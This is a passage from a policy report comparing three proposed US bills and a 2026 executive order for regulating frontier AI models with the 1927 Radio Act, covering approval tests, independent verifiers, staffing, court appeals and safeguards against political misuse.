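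Broadcasters in the 1920s knew what they were agreeing to, because Hoover's conferences published their recommendations and a station could see which wavelengths its neighbors had received. The August framework was secret, so a developer could not easily tell whether officials were treating its rivals the same way.

These differences suggest that the informal system of 2026 could last longer than Hoover's, but its legal basis is still narrow. If a court ruled that using a model online was not an export, officials would lose their clearest threat, and the reviews would depend much more on goodwill, as Hoover's assignments did after July 1926.

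### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals, none of which is law, to give the government's power a firmer legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, written by two Democrats and one Republican in the House.

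All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences, shown here beside the Radio Act:

| | Radio Act of 1927 | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval necessary in advance? | Yes | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes, before release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
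| Who examines the applicant or model? | The commission, largely on evidence from applicants and their rivals | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides? | Five commissioners | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |

The Radio Act's test for approving licenses let commissioners weigh almost anything about a station. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because most models would need no approval. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Officials would still have to predict the harm, but they could not use that test to reject a model for giving bad political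 answers.

The SAFE AI draft would let the Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's discretion would depend on the safety standards the regulator wrote. The wording of the test matters most in the MONITOR Act, because a developer could not release a covered model until someone decided it had passed. A vague test would give officials a reason to delay any model they disliked.

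How well an approval requirement works depends on the people who do the reviews. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a regulatory plan from OpenAI, argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Suppose a regulator has enough staff to examine ten models a year and companies finish twenty. Under the MONITOR Act, the other ten would have to wait, which would harm their developers. If the law only let the government block dangerous models, those ten would reach the public without a government examination, and the public would bear the harm instead. The radio commission dealt with its own staff shortage by extending temporary licenses.

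Funding is already a problem for the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as benchmarking. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also provided no new money for its regulator.

Independent verification organizations would reduce the government's workload, but under the July bill the largest developers would have hired their own verifiers. A verifier that depends on five or so clients has a reason to keep them happy. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would have had the government license verifiers and would have required yearly reports on their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more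 independent. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government would do the testing, but it would have to compete with the same companies to hire evaluators.

Any of these systems would take time to build. The July bill gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The radio commission needed nearly 21 months from the signing of the Radio Act to put its national plan into effect, and AI models change much more in that time than transmitters did.

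**Appeals to the courts.** The July FRONTIER bill provided for an expedited hearing and put the burden of proof on the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, also promises due process under the SAFE AI draft. Either proposal would give developers more protection than export-control law does.

A hearing helps only if the developer can challenge the evidence. Under the June order, the tests for deciding which models are covered are classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." Secrecy is reasonable when people could learn from the results how to attack a power grid, but Congress could still let a judge and the developer's security-cleared lawyers see the results. Appeals also need to be quick. Robert Shuler's station stayed off the air throughout his appeal,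 and an AI company that wins after a year may find that its model is obsolete.

The radio commission issued short licenses, so stations had to renew them often and lost the right to broadcast if the commission did nothing. The July FRONTIER bill would instead put the burden of renewal on the government. A provisional order against a model would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the restriction would end unless officials made a new finding to renew it.

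Even if its approvals never expired, the MONITOR Act could put the same pressure on AI companies that short licenses once put on broadcasters. A company that released a new model every three months would need the government's permission as often as a radio station did in 1929, and it would have little reason to criticize officials while its next model was under review.

**Protection against political use**

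In 1926 many senators refused to let one cabinet officer decide who could broadcast, especially one who might run for president. All three AI bills would give the decision to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President can dismiss. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary would also appoint the official in charge of the system, who would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term.

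A commission would give less protection today than those senators hoped. The FCC has several members, yet a judge found in November that its early review of ABC's licenses was probably retaliation for speech. The Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. A narrow standard and public reasons for each decision would probably do more to prevent abuse than having several people vote on it.

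The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how officials could misuse the secret framework. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published rules or decisions, outsiders would struggle to tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one. The think tank wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses.

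A new AI statute would not automatically replace the government's existing powers. Congress repealed the 1912 Act when it passed the Radio Act, but an AI law that left export controls untouched would let officials use them to bypass the new law's hearings and deadlines. The July FRONTIER bill addressed this by making its own procedure the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

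Closing the other routes is also risky, because the new procedure might be too slow or too narrow in an emergency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers for arguably making it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The June controls had targeted Anthropic, so it had both a commercial interest in limiting such powers and a reasonable complaint about how officials had used them.
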